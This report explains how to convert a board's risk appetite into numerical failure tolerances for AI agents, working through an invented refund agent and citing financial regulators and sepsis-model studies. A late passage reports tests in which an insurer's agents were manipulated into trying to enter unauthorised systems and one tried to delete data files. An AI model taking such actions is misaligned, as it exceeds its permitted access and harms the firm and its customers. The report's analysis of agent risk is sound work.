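# Turning a board's risk appetite into acceptable error rates for AI agents

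## Risk appetite, risk tolerance and what counts as an agent failure

Risk appetite is the total amount and kinds of risk an organisation is willing to take to reach its aims. The term is used in corporate risk management, especially in banking, where supervisors expect a board to write down its appetite and make sure the rest of the firm keeps to it. Boards state much of their appetite in words rather than numbers. For example, a board might declare a "low appetite for operational risk" and leave its managers to work out what that allows.

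The people who run AI agents need something more exact than "low". An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as issuing a payment or changing a customer's record, with limited human direction. Somebody has to decide how often it may get things wrong, how much money it may lose, and when it must stop or ask a person. Turning the board's words into usable numbers takes several steps, and the oldest of them have nothing to do with AI.

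### From the boardroom to the business line

The usual starting point is the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The FSB, an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote it with the largest banks and insurers in mind. More recently, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published 12 practices for AI for public comment.

The 2013 definitions start with risk capacity, which is the most risk a firm can assume with its present resources before it breaches a constraint such as its regulatory capital, its need for cash, the limits of its systems and staff, or its duties to customers and investors. Risk appetite is the aggregate level and types of risk the firm is willing to assume within that capacity. The risk appetite statement sets out this appetite in writing. It should contain quantitative measures as well as qualitative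 statements, and address matters that are hard to quantify, such as reputation and misconduct. Risk limits are quantitative measures that divide the aggregate risk appetite among business lines, legal entities and categories of risk. The risk profile is an assessment of the firm's actual exposure at one point in time.

For example, a hypothetical company would break its loan agreements if it lost $50 million in a year (capacity). Its board will accept losses of $10 million (appetite). The chief risk officer allots $500,000 of that to the agent that handles refunds (a limit), and the refunds department currently expects to lose $350,000 (profile).

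The FSB also makes the board responsible for approving the statement, which it develops with the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer. Those executives translate it into targets and constraints for each business line, and the head of each line is accountable for staying within them. Internal auditors or another independent assessor check whether the framework's design is sound and whether staff catch breaches and report them upwards. The FSB observes that boards which approve the statement tend to understand it better than boards which only "receive" or "note" it, and it suggests that supervisors read the minutes for signs that the board approved the statement without scrutiny. The framework also covers outsourced work, so it would apply to an agent that a bank rents from a supplier.

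Norman Marks, a retired chief risk officer who has argued against risk appetite for years, reports a practitioner's finding that in many banks the board and management agree limits but don't share them with everyone who runs the business day to day. This is one person's impression, reported second-hand. If it is right, the gap would be worse with an agent, because an agent can't check with a colleague and nobody will have configured the limit.

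The FSB uses the terms "risk appetite" and "risk limits" but not "risk tolerance", noting in a footnote that authors use all three with slightly different meanings. The caution is reasonable, because definitions of tolerance vary. Marks lists some of them in *What is risk appetite and how does it differ from risk tolerance?* COSO, an American body whose risk frameworks many companies follow, defines tolerance as acceptable variation around a target, so a firm that aims for 90% customer satisfaction might accept anything from 88% to 95%. ISO, the international standards body, defines it as readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment. The accounting firm Ernst & Young defines it as a specific maximum for each relevant risk.

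Tolerance here means the highest acceptable rate or amount of one specified kind of failure, stated as a number, such as "one in 10,000 cases", rather than a description like "very low". This is close to Ernst & Young's use of the term. The FSB would probably call it a risk limit.

### Published statements and their gaps

Most of what organisations publish about their risk appetite is too vague to give a number. Legal & General, a British insurer and asset manager, accepts some operational risk but has "very limited appetite for large operational losses" (*Risk management supplement 2025*). A reader can't tell what counts as a large loss or how many in a year would be too many. Managers inside the company get more detail, through "risk and capital mandates" that set tolerances for specific exposures, and the board sees a dashboard of actual positions against limits.

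The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Risk and Compliance Management Framework* (2026) grades risk appetite as none, limited, balanced or high. The bank's appetite for operational risk ranges from limited to high, but it has no appetite for compliance risk, "reinforcing zero tolerance for willful or negligent breaches". That wording fits staff who break rules deliberately or carelessly. An AI agent's breach is not obviously willful or negligent, so somebody still has to decide whether the zero tolerance applies to it. The bank backs its scale with quantitative metrics but doesn't publish them in the framework.

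New Zealand's central bank is more candid about what zero means. It runs a scheme that repays depositors up to $100,000 each when a bank or other deposit taker fails. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *DCS Risk Appetite Statement* (2025) says the bank "will not tolerate" fraud or intentional lawbreaking, but that such incidents "may still happen" and that it will investigate them when they do. Zero here describes the bank's response to incidents rather than a forecast that none will occur. The bank also makes a useful trade-off explicit. It has a low appetite for delay in paying depositors and a medium appetite for uncertainty about what each is entitled to, because a faster payout leaves less time to check. In effect, it will accept some wrong payments to pay depositors sooner. It doesn't say how many, and a company with a refund agent would need that figure.

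Some guidance tries to supply the missing step. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, pairs made-up appetite statements with tolerances. In one example, a retailer wants disruptions to its websites "minimized", so it lets regional managers permit outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers. This tolerance is much more specific than the appetite, but it doesn't limit how often outages can happen, so a four-hour outage every day would be allowed. In another example, a university accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of student laptops, but no period is stated. The samples in *Creating Cyber Risk Tolerance Statements*, from the FAIR Institute, an industry group for measuring cyber risk, are more precise about time. One allows a phishing click rate of up to 2%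 across the workforce per quarter.

Quinn and colleagues also say that when no control brings a risk within its tolerance at a sensible cost, managers must either revisit the tolerance with their superiors or avoid the risk, which may mean redesigning the system.

### Agents, cases and failures

Researchers don't agree on what an agent is. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the definitions "nebulous" and, instead of adding another, set tests for the 30 products they catalogued. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), use tools to change things as well as converse, and adapt to new tasks. An agent that only issues refunds would fail the last test but could still send money to the wrong person, so an agent in this report doesn't have to adapt to new tasks.

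An agent works in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, as defined in the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A refund agent might look up the order on one pass, check the returns policy on another and issue the payment on a later one. Each of these is an action. A case is the whole piece of work, from the customer's request until the agent closes it or passes it on, and may take 20 actions.

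Any error rate for such a system depends on four choices: what counts as a failure, how severe it is, what unit the rate is measured per, and what period it covers. People can easily choose the unit and the period by accident when they report whatever the logging software counts.

An agent fails when its actions or their result break a stated requirement, whether or not anyone notices. An agent that pays the correct refund after opening a medical record it had no permission to read has failed, even if the customer is happy. The requirement must be written down beforehand, or the failure count will depend on who happens to object. Complaints are a poor substitute for that count because customers complain when they receive too little but rarely when they receive too much.

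Near misses also count as agent failures. The Reserve Bank of Australia's definition of an incident includes events that could have done harm but that staff avoided or contained in time. Similarly, if an agent orders a wrong payment and a later check blocks it, the agent has still failed. A company that counts only the errors that led to losses will underestimate how often the agent fails, and will see more losses than it expects if it ever removes the check. Handovers are harder to classify. Asking for help with a hard case is part of the agent's job, but an agent that asks every time is useless, so a company that wants needless handovers to count as failures must write a requirement about them.

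A severity class groups failures with consequences of similar size. This report uses three classes, minor, serious and severe, which cost $20, $2,000 and $1,000,000 per failure in the invented refund operation. A single failure rate covering all three would hide differences in cost that matter to a board. For example, 100 minor failures cost $2,000, while 99 minor failures and one severe failure give the same failure rate but cost just over $1 million. A case with several things wrong counts once, in its worst class.

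### The unit and the period

Suppose that 1% of cases fail and that each case takes 20 actions. If actions fail independently of one another, and any one bad action spoils the case, then the failure rate per action, *p*, satisfies

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.01

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05%. The conversion in the other direction is more alarming: an agent that gets 99% of its actions right will get only about 82% of its 20-action cases right. A supplier could therefore advertise 99.95% accuracy while a customer measured 99%, for the same agent in the same week, and neither would be lying.

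Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that misreads the returns policy at the start of a case may get every later action wrong too. If every failing case went that way, a 1% error rate per action would mean a 1% error rate per case. An agent may also correct some of its own mistakes before they matter, so the rate per action can rise without changing the rate per case. Counting failed cases is therefore a more reliable way to get the rate per case than calculating it from the rate per action.

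The figure also depends on the unit used. The table shows the same level of performance in different units for a hypothetical agent that handles 1,000,000 refund cases a year, assuming failures are independent.

| Unit | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Case | 1% |
| Action, at 20 actions per case | about 0.05% |
| Customer, at 5 cases a year | about 4.9% meet at least one failure in the year |
| Hour, with the agent running day and night | a little over 1 failure |

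Counting failures per customer makes sense when harm builds up in the same people. A rate per hour helps a manager who wants to know how much damage an agent could do before anyone notices, but it doubles when the agent works twice as fast, even if the quality of its work stays the same. A rate per action is the easiest to manipulate, because a developer can improve it by adding trivial steps that never fail. A rate per case has neither problem, and the case is what the customer came for, so this report uses failures per case by default from here on.

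A tolerance measured over a long period can hide a short run of failures. A tolerance of 1% over a year allows this agent 10,000 failures, so it could get half of one week's cases wrong, about 9,600, make no other errors, and still finish the year within tolerance. A weekly tolerance would catch the bad week, but one week has too few cases to reveal much about rare kinds of failure.

### The case against risk appetite

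Some experienced practitioners think risk appetite is itself a bad idea. Marks, in *Risk Appetite & Common Sense*, doesn't see how there can be an "amount" of risk. He argues that employee safety, currency movements and broken supply chains don't add up to one number, and that a separate appetite for each would have people making decisions on one source of risk at a time. He calls wording like "we have a modest appetite for" vacuous. He once advised a charity that sends staff into war zones. The chair of its audit committee asked what the risk appetite should be, and Marks couldn't see how any answer would help the charity decide when to pull people out.

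He also objects that a ceiling on risk that ignores reward will produce bad decisions, since people who would not risk $50 to win $50 may well risk it to win a million. Chapelle, in *The missing piece in operational risk appetite*, likewise calls it illogical to set an appetite for operational risk without reference to reward. Alex Sidorenko, who heads the firm Risk Academy, would drop the concept of risk appetite for non-financial companies, though he accepts that it may work in banks.

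Critics of risk appetite statements have a little survey evidence. Marks (2019), in *Do Risk Appetite Statements Add Value?*, cites a study by the consultancy Baringa Partners in which only about 15% of respondents strongly agreed that the statements are clearly linked to the firm's strategy, while about 30% disagreed. More than half fell somewhere in between, so the study is weak evidence against the statements.

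However, Marks (2022), in *Revisiting the Concept of Risk Appetite*, accepts that people need to know where the limits are, and he wants risk limits "with specific numbers and guidance" instead of statements of attitude. A tolerance of one serious failure in 10,000 cases is such a limit. A manager can count an agent's failures, compare the count with the tolerance and switch the agent off if it exceeds the limit. Marks also objects, in a commentary on the FSB's principles, that nobody can define in advance every risk a decision-maker might take. Severity classes partly avoid this problem because they sort failures by consequence, without needing a complete list of causes.

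His own remedy is to bring the right people together and give them reliable information. That is good advice for entering a new market, but it doesn't help with refunds that software settles in seconds, thousands of times a day. Managers can give an agent guidance in prose, and it may behave sensibly. To find out whether it does, they still have to count its failures and compare the count with a limit.

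Describing risk appetite as "low" still doesn't account for reward. A 1% failure rate could be well worth accepting in an agent that saves millions and replaces clerks who got 3% of cases wrong, but a poor deal in an agent that saves nothing. To judge whether the rate is acceptable, a company must estimate what the failures cost and decide how much it will pay for the agent's work.

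## Deriving failure rates from a loss budget

Suppose a board states that the company has "low appetite for customer losses, none for data disclosure". The company's refund agent handles 1,000,000 cases a year, and the agent's manager wants to know how many it may get wrong. (The company and all its figures are invented.) Data disclosure needs separate treatment because "none" leaves no amount to divide. For "low", someone has to choose a dollar figure, because no calculation can supply it. Here the chief risk officer has allotted the agent $500,000 of the $10 million in losses that the board will accept from all sources. Another officer could have chosen $300,000 and followed the board's wording just as faithfully.

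### From a budget to three rates

The manager splits the loss budget into $200,000 for minor failures, $200,000 for serious ones and $100,000 for severe ones. Dividing each share by the cost of one failure gives the number of failures the budget can pay for in a year. Dividing that number by the cases handled gives the tolerance:

tolerance = budget share ÷ (cases × loss per failure)

| Severity class | Budget share | Loss per failure | Failures a year | Tolerance |
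|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $200,000 | $20 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Serious | $200,000 | $2,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Severe | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |

A tenth of a failure a year means one failure every ten years on average.

The arithmetic is easy, but even AI developers don't seem to publish it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the developers' safety policies and found none that expressed risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

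The Financial Stability Board wants appetite statements to contain loss measures that managers can split up and add back together. Average losses meet this requirement because they add up even when the failures are not independent, as Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. An agent that used up all three tolerances would therefore cost $500,000 a year on average, or 50 cents a case.

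The manager can split the $500,000 among the three types of failure in any way, so it makes sense to put more of the budget where failures are expensive to prevent. If minor errors are hard to prevent and serious ones are easy, the manager could move $100,000 from serious to minor. The tolerances would become 1.5% for minor errors and 1 in 20,000 for serious ones.

If the number of cases doubles and the budget stays the same, every tolerance halves, so an agent could exceed its tolerance even if its error rate hasn't risen. The company could instead fix the budget at 50 cents a case. The tolerances would then stay the same, but the total loss would grow with the number of cases, and someone would have to check that it didn't reduce the rest of the board's $10 million.

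Estimates of loss per failure should also account for the many failures that do no harm. Srivastava multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that it leads to harm despite the controls, and by the average severity of that harm. Suppose a wrong payment costs $2,000 if nothing stops it, and a later check stops nine in ten. The average loss per failure is then $200, and the tolerable rate of serious failures rises to 1 in 1,000.

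That places a lot of trust in one check, and Srivastava would give a control credit only after tests have shown that it works on realistic failures. *From Code to Conscience* (Magee and Saviano, 2025) describes research on patient messages drafted by AI in Epic's MyChart system, in which 7% of the advice risked severe harm if the patient followed it. Doctors and other staff edited fewer than a third of the drafts. Good drafts need no editing, so this doesn't prove that the bad ones got through, but it would be rash to assume that reviewers caught nine in ten. In the refund example, the $20, $2,000 and $1,000,000 are average losses per failure with the existing checks in place.

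### The average year and the bad year

If severe failures occur independently at an average rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one in any year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. One such failure costs $1,000,000, twice the annual budget.

The average of $500,000 therefore describes almost no actual year. In about nine years out of ten the agent has no severe failure, loses about $400,000, and looks comfortably under budget. In nearly all the other years it loses about $1.4 million.

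Expected loss is the probability-weighted average of all possible losses. Loss at a confidence level is the amount that annual losses do not exceed in that share of years. For this agent, losses stay within about $450,000 in 90% of years. The figure is $1.4 million at 95% and about $2.4 million at 99.9%, which includes years with two severe failures. A board that asked only for the 90% figure would not learn about severe failures.

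Banks already separate the two. As Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain, a bank treats expected credit losses as a cost of business and holds capital against the distance from there to a much worse outcome, which the international rules put at the 99.9% level. (Both work at the Federal Reserve but write for themselves.)

A board might decide that it cares more about the bad year than the average one, and ask to be 99% sure of a year without a severe failure. The rate *r* must then satisfy

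e^(−1,000,000 *r*) = 0.99

which gives *r* ≈ 0.00000001, or about 1 in 100 million. This is ten times stricter than the tolerance from the budget. The average severe loss would be only $10,000 a year, leaving $90,000 of that share unspent. Both rates are correct answers, but to different questions, and a board that says only "low" hasn't said which one it is asking. The tolerance of 1 in 10 million keeps the average within budget and does no more than that.

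The problem gets worse if severe failures vary in size. Suppose nine in ten cost $100,000 and the tenth costs $9.1 million. The average is still $1,000,000, so the formula still gives 1 in 10 million. But the company now has about a 1% chance each year of losing $9.1 million through its refund agent, which is nearly all the risk the board will accept from all sources combined.

Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large ones make up much of the total. A company's past average is a poor guide because its records probably don't contain the losses that matter most. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that agent losses could be heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control extreme risks. Insurers normally manage uncertain claims by pooling many customers, but pooling stops working when a single claim can outweigh all the others.

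Frequency and cost can also rise together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions with an agent, about 3% of them under attack. An attack made harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach. Multiplying the separate averages of these factors gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the true average was $1,775. The loss at the 99.9% level was $373,084, or 210 times the average, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the ratios aren't forecasts for any real agent. But a manager who estimates the cost of a wrong payment from normal conditions will get too low a number if most wrong payments happen during attacks. Once there are enough actual failures, averaging their costs avoids this problem.

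The probabilities above for the refund agent all assume that failures are independent, but a shared cause can make many cases fail at once. Suppose someone garbles the returns policy that the agent reads, and every case for one day becomes a serious failure. The agent would use up its annual allowance of serious failures in the first hour. By the end of the day, it would have about 2,740 serious failures, costing about $5.5 million.

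Srivastava calls this a stressed loss, meaning the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, with its assumptions listed and no probability attached. An organisation should check in advance whether it could survive such a loss. He would report a loss at a confidence level only where the company has a defensible distribution of losses, and almost no company has one for a new agent. The refund company could survive its bad day, which would cost $5.5 million, because the board's limit is $10 million.

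### False alarms, misses and the board

A failure rate doesn't show the direction of the errors. Petro's *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, an article for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, argues that decisions about AI accuracy look technical but are governance choices, with consequences for stakeholders, costs and reputation. It uses examples from health care.

Such a decision can have serious consequences. For example, hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to alert staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold chosen by their health system. A low threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

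Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and raised about six false alerts for every true one. That is roughly 400 misses and 3,800 false alarms, or an overall error rate of about 13%.

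Judging the model by error rate alone would lead the hospital to switch it off, because a model that never raised an alert would have had a lower error rate, 3.3%, despite missing all 1,049 cases.

To explain why that is wrong, someone has to say how many false alerts one caught case is worth. At this threshold the answer must be at least six when counting by hospital stay, and more when counting by individual prediction. Tuttle and colleagues counted 24 false alerts for every true one when they judged each prediction separately, and they doubt that clinical staff could sustain that.

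A hospital also can't simply copy another hospital's threshold for flagging sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at one system and 37 at another. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis.

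Directors don't have to pick the threshold, but they do have to decide how to trade off misses against false alarms. Petro (2025), in *The Right Questions To Ask About AI in the Boardroom*, says that the kind of mistake matters as much as the number, and that when a board doesn't choose, the vendor, the developer or the operating team does, often invisibly. In his lending example, a bank can have its model spread errors more evenly across groups of applicants. The bank then lends to borrowers whom older scoring overlooked, and more loans default. Petro would have the board write into its risk appetite statement that it accepts those losses.

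Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms, because an alert that never fired gives people nothing to complain about. HSJ's *The AI risks that NHS boards are missing* argues that governance in British hospitals "is not governance at all" if it can't detect false negatives.

The refund agent faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It can err by refusing a valid claim or by paying an invalid one, and an overly cautious agent could wrongly refuse 10,000 customers while staying within its 1% tolerance for minor failures. If the board minds wrongful refusals more than overpayments, the manager should split the tolerance, for example into 0.3% for wrongful refusals and 0.7% for wrongful payments.

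### Other ways to choose the number

A company could skip the loss budget and require the agent to do at least as well as the people it replaces. Suppose the refund clerks got 3% of cases wrong by small amounts. That was 30,000 minor failures a year, costing $600,000, which is more than the agent's entire $500,000 budget. Either the company was accepting more loss than its board would have approved, or the budget is too strict. Srivastava calls the relevant quantity incremental loss, which is the loss with the agent minus the loss there would have been without it. If the agent makes minor errors at the tolerated 1% rate, its incremental loss from them is minus $400,000.

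Few companies know how often their staff are wrong, and it is hard to find out. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's timing with that of clinicians, using the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the sign that somebody suspected sepsis. For the patients it correctly flagged, the model's median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four health systems. But the study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out any case that every clinician missed. A company that grades its refund agent against the clerks' old decisions will likewise miss the clerks' mistakes, and will mark the agent wrong whenever it gets those cases right.

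An agent and a team of clerks can also have the same average error rate but very different losses on a bad day. A hundred clerks probably won't all misread a confusing new policy in the same way, but copies of one agent may well do so. The Financial Stability Board says that limits may refer to market practice but shouldn't be based strictly on comparison with peers, and the same caution seems right when comparing agents with clerks.

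A company can also weigh losses against benefits, as critics like Marks would prefer, since they object to risk ceilings that ignore reward. If the agent saves $3 a case compared with a clerk, it pays for itself until its losses reach $3 a case, six times the present budget. If every failure were minor, the company could get 15% of its refunds wrong and still break even, but few boards would accept that error rate. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to use an agent at all, but much less useful for deciding how many customers it may let down.

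A third method, based on British safety law, is to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose the agent has 100 serious failures a year, each costing $2,000. An extra check that costs $50,000 and halves the failures would save $100,000, so the company should buy it. A further check that costs $150,000 and halves them again would save only $50,000. The company would reject that check under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but might have to buy it under the safety test, which allows a company to refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The company would have to decide whether three to one is enough.

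The test of disproportion gives people a reason to keep improving an agent that already meets its tolerance, which a tolerance alone does not. Its drawback is that the final rate emerges only after the engineers have done their work. Srivastava wants the acceptable rate fixed before testing begins, which stops people from adjusting it to fit the result. A company can use the loss budget to set a ceiling and the test of disproportion to decide how far below it to go.

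### Zero appetite and harms without a price

The board's remaining limit is "none for data disclosure". With a budget of zero, the formula gives a tolerance of zero, which nobody can guarantee for an agent that reads customer records. Taken literally, this limit bans the agent, which the board probably didn't intend.

The company should arguably make disclosure impossible wherever it can. Nagaraj and Lee argue that money held in reserve doesn't help against irreversible harm, such as a leaked dataset. In their model, when such harm is large enough, only prevention can keep it within limits, however much the company spends on detection and recovery. The proof assumes that human reviewers can't stop the harmful action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee concede that where reviewers can stop some of these actions, review can partly replace prevention.

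For the refund agent, prevention would mean using software outside the AI model to restrict the agent to the logged-in customer's record. This would block most of the ways it could disclose a customer's details to the wrong person. The agent could still send the right customer's details to the wrong email address, so someone has to set an acceptable rate above zero for the disclosures that remain possible.

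Before anyone agrees to a small failure rate, they need to multiply it by the expected number of sessions. In their worked example, Nagaraj and Lee set a hard limit on irreversible catastrophes of 1 in 1,000 per session. At a million sessions a year, that would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year. The figure is only illustrative, and another constraint in their model pushes the actual rate far lower, but a busy committee could easily approve a limit of "0.1%" without doing this calculation.

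Srivastava uses zero differently, as a prohibition. One observed violation means the system has failed the requirement, and missing evidence counts as "unresolved", never as safe. In his invented example, a refund agent must not complete any unauthorised refund. There is no realistic evidence on whether it would, so the agent gets a 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets instead of full deployment. New Zealand's central bank uses zero for fraud in much the same way, as a rule about how to respond to evidence.

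A deeper objection is that some harms have no price. Nagaraj and Lee say that there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a compliance breach, and that setting one only hides a value judgement in a constant. Srivastava likewise refuses to convert harms to privacy or dignity into money and add them to financial losses.

They have a point, but the calculation doesn't require pricing a disclosure. The dollar figures were only a way to work out how many failures the company would accept, and a board can state that directly. A limit of one disclosure in ten years, for example, means an acceptable failure rate of 1 in 10 million at this volume.

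A separate tolerance doesn't remove the value judgement. If the company declines to spend $900,000 a year to cut disclosures from ten a year to one, it has valued avoiding each one at less than $100,000, regardless of its policy. But a separate tolerance does stop a manager from offsetting a leak against savings on refunds. Nagaraj and Lee would let the privacy office own the limit on data exposure and the finance department own the limit on losses, and would leave any trade-off between them to the board or a company-wide risk committee. Magee and Saviano want hospital boards to set their thresholds before a dilemma arises, so that they know when to intervene.

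### Whose losses, and who guessed them

The $20 lost in a minor failure can fall on the company or the customer. When the agent pays a customer $20 too little, the company is $20 better off. Suppose half of all minor failures are underpayments, and the company enters these at zero because it counts only its own losses. The average cost of a minor failure falls to $10, and the tolerance doubles to 2%. The agent may then make 20,000 minor errors a year, costing customers $200,000 that the budget doesn't include.

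A firm can address this by counting losses no matter who bears them. The Financial Stability Board's principles point in this direction, since they require firms to consider customers' interests when setting limits. Counting customers' losses is sometimes in the firm's own interest too. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the case to illustrate silent failures, meaning those that no monitoring system flags. She classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent. The true share is probably higher, because an incident only becomes public if somebody eventually notices it, and a customer who is wrongly told that he isn't eligible for a refund may just believe it.

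Finally, the costs are guesses. The insurance literature is no better supplied: *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which tries to price the risk of AI agents, borrows its scale of losses from cyberattacks, software outages and other AI incidents, and treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims. The tolerance moves in exact proportion to any mistake, in the opposite direction:

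| Severity class | Assumed loss | Tolerance | If the true loss is ten times higher | If it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Serious | $2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe | $1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

If a serious failure really costs $20,000 and the company keeps its old tolerance, serious failures alone could cost $2 million a year, four times the whole budget.

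How long such a mistake lasts depends on the class of failure. An agent running at its tolerances produces almost 200 minor failures a week, so if the company finds them, the finance department can replace the $20 estimate with a measured average within a month. Serious failures happen about twice a week, and a few months of them should reveal a tenfold error. Severe failures happen once in ten years, and a single loss would be weak evidence of the average if losses are heavy-tailed. The tolerance of 1 in 10 million will therefore depend for years on a guessed cost. If $10 million seemed just as plausible when the company made that guess, the tolerance should have been 1 in 100 million.

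## Numerical tolerances set by regulators, safety industries and AI developers

A company that doesn't trust its own cost estimates could look for a tolerance set by someone with more experience. Financial regulators already expect boards to write down their risk appetite, but they mostly tell firms to choose the numbers themselves.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices for AI

The FSB published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June as a draft for comment. Under its first practice, on strategy and oversight, boards consider AI risks when they set risk appetite and tolerance. The FSB had avoided the word "tolerance" in 2013, but the draft defines it as the boundaries of specific risks that a firm can take or withstand. A boundary needn't be a number, and the FSB's own example is a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas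 of the business. A bank with such a ban still needs numbers for the agents it allows.

The ninth practice, on performance, is closer to a numerical tolerance. Firms set thresholds that separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that point to a serious problem. The thresholds cover accuracy, stability (whether the same task gives the same result on different days) and several other measures. Like Srivastava, the FSB prefers firms to set them before the system produces any output.

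The FSB concedes that this "might be harder" for agents. An assessor has to judge whether the agent reached its objective and whether its actions along the way were appropriate, which the FSB calls a live area of research. A refund manager would have the same difficulty. The manager can easily specify in advance that the agent must pay the correct amount, but listing every record it may open is much harder. The company can still set the tolerable failure rate before testing, even if it later has to add to the list of what counts as a failure.

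In one of the FSB's case studies, a large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the non-AI model already in use. In tests the new model didn't consistently do so, and its training data didn't represent production data. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model. It didn't need a regulator to set a threshold because it could use the old model's performance as one. A company has no such baseline if its agent does something no earlier system did.

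Elsewhere the FSB describes controls without giving numbers. For example, a firm might require two people to authorise an agent's payment "above a certain value".

The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now wants more intensive human oversight where the risk is higher, and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The firm still has to choose the level of risk at which each trigger applies.

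The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase that JPMorgan Chase and others had objected to. It now warns instead that agents don't think the way people do and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. The change should discourage managers from simply using the clerks' error rate as an agent's tolerance.

DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) notes that the practices remain voluntary. DIGIT also describes a case study of a large life insurer, whose tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Findings like these are hard to turn into a failure rate, because the rate depends on how many people attack the agent and how hard they try.

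### Should a regulator choose the number?

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large banks and other capital-market firms, supported most of the practices in the FSB's draft but asked the FSB not to let them become "prescriptive supervisory expectations". The FSB scales its controls by "materiality", roughly how much a use of AI matters to the firm and its customers, but does not define the term. GFMA supports leaving it undefined, arguing that a specific threshold could contradict the aim of flexible guidance, that firms are best placed to judge their own uses, and that rigid rules for a particular technology would quickly become obsolete.

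GFMA's members aren't neutral, because they would have to meet any number that regulators set. But they are probably right that one failure rate for every agent would be useless. A rate that suits $20 refunds would be reckless for large securities trades. That doesn't excuse a firm from setting numbers for its own agents.

GFMA also says that most of the large language models banks use come from a few suppliers, who don't give banks access to their training data, testing methods or validation data. A bank can count failures on its own cases, but it can't easily check the supplier's figures.

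Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the draft from the opposite position, arguing that practices addressed to individual firms can't deal with a risk that "emerges only in the aggregate". Its example is a crypto crash in October 2025, when algorithms sold at the same time and triggered roughly $19.3 billion in forced liquidations.

Tolerances set by individual firms also don't limit how many firms fail at once. Suppose 50 banks each accept one severe agent failure in ten years. If the failures are independent, a regulator should expect about five a year across the industry. If all 50 banks rely on the same model, they could instead all fail on the same day once in ten years, and each would still be within its tolerance. A firm has little reason to account for this shared risk, so there is a good case for a regulator to set a limit here.

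The FSB has no power to impose a numerical tolerance. But the law firm Skadden, in its briefing *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they create no new standard. A bank with no thresholds for its agents may have to explain why.

### National rules

The US guidance that banks' model-risk staff know best does not cover AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced a revised version from the three federal banking regulators in April. The guidance deals with the risks of relying on quantitative models, for instance in credit scoring. It excludes generative and agentic AI models because, the OCC explains, they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

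The guidance sets no maximum failure rate, even for the models it covers. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* describes it as having no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and as aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and that the agencies planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. According to a commentary in American Banker, the agencies excluded agents because the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, but banks still need to govern them.

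In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover AI agents. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and match their controls to the rating. Each firm would set its own acceptable error rates.

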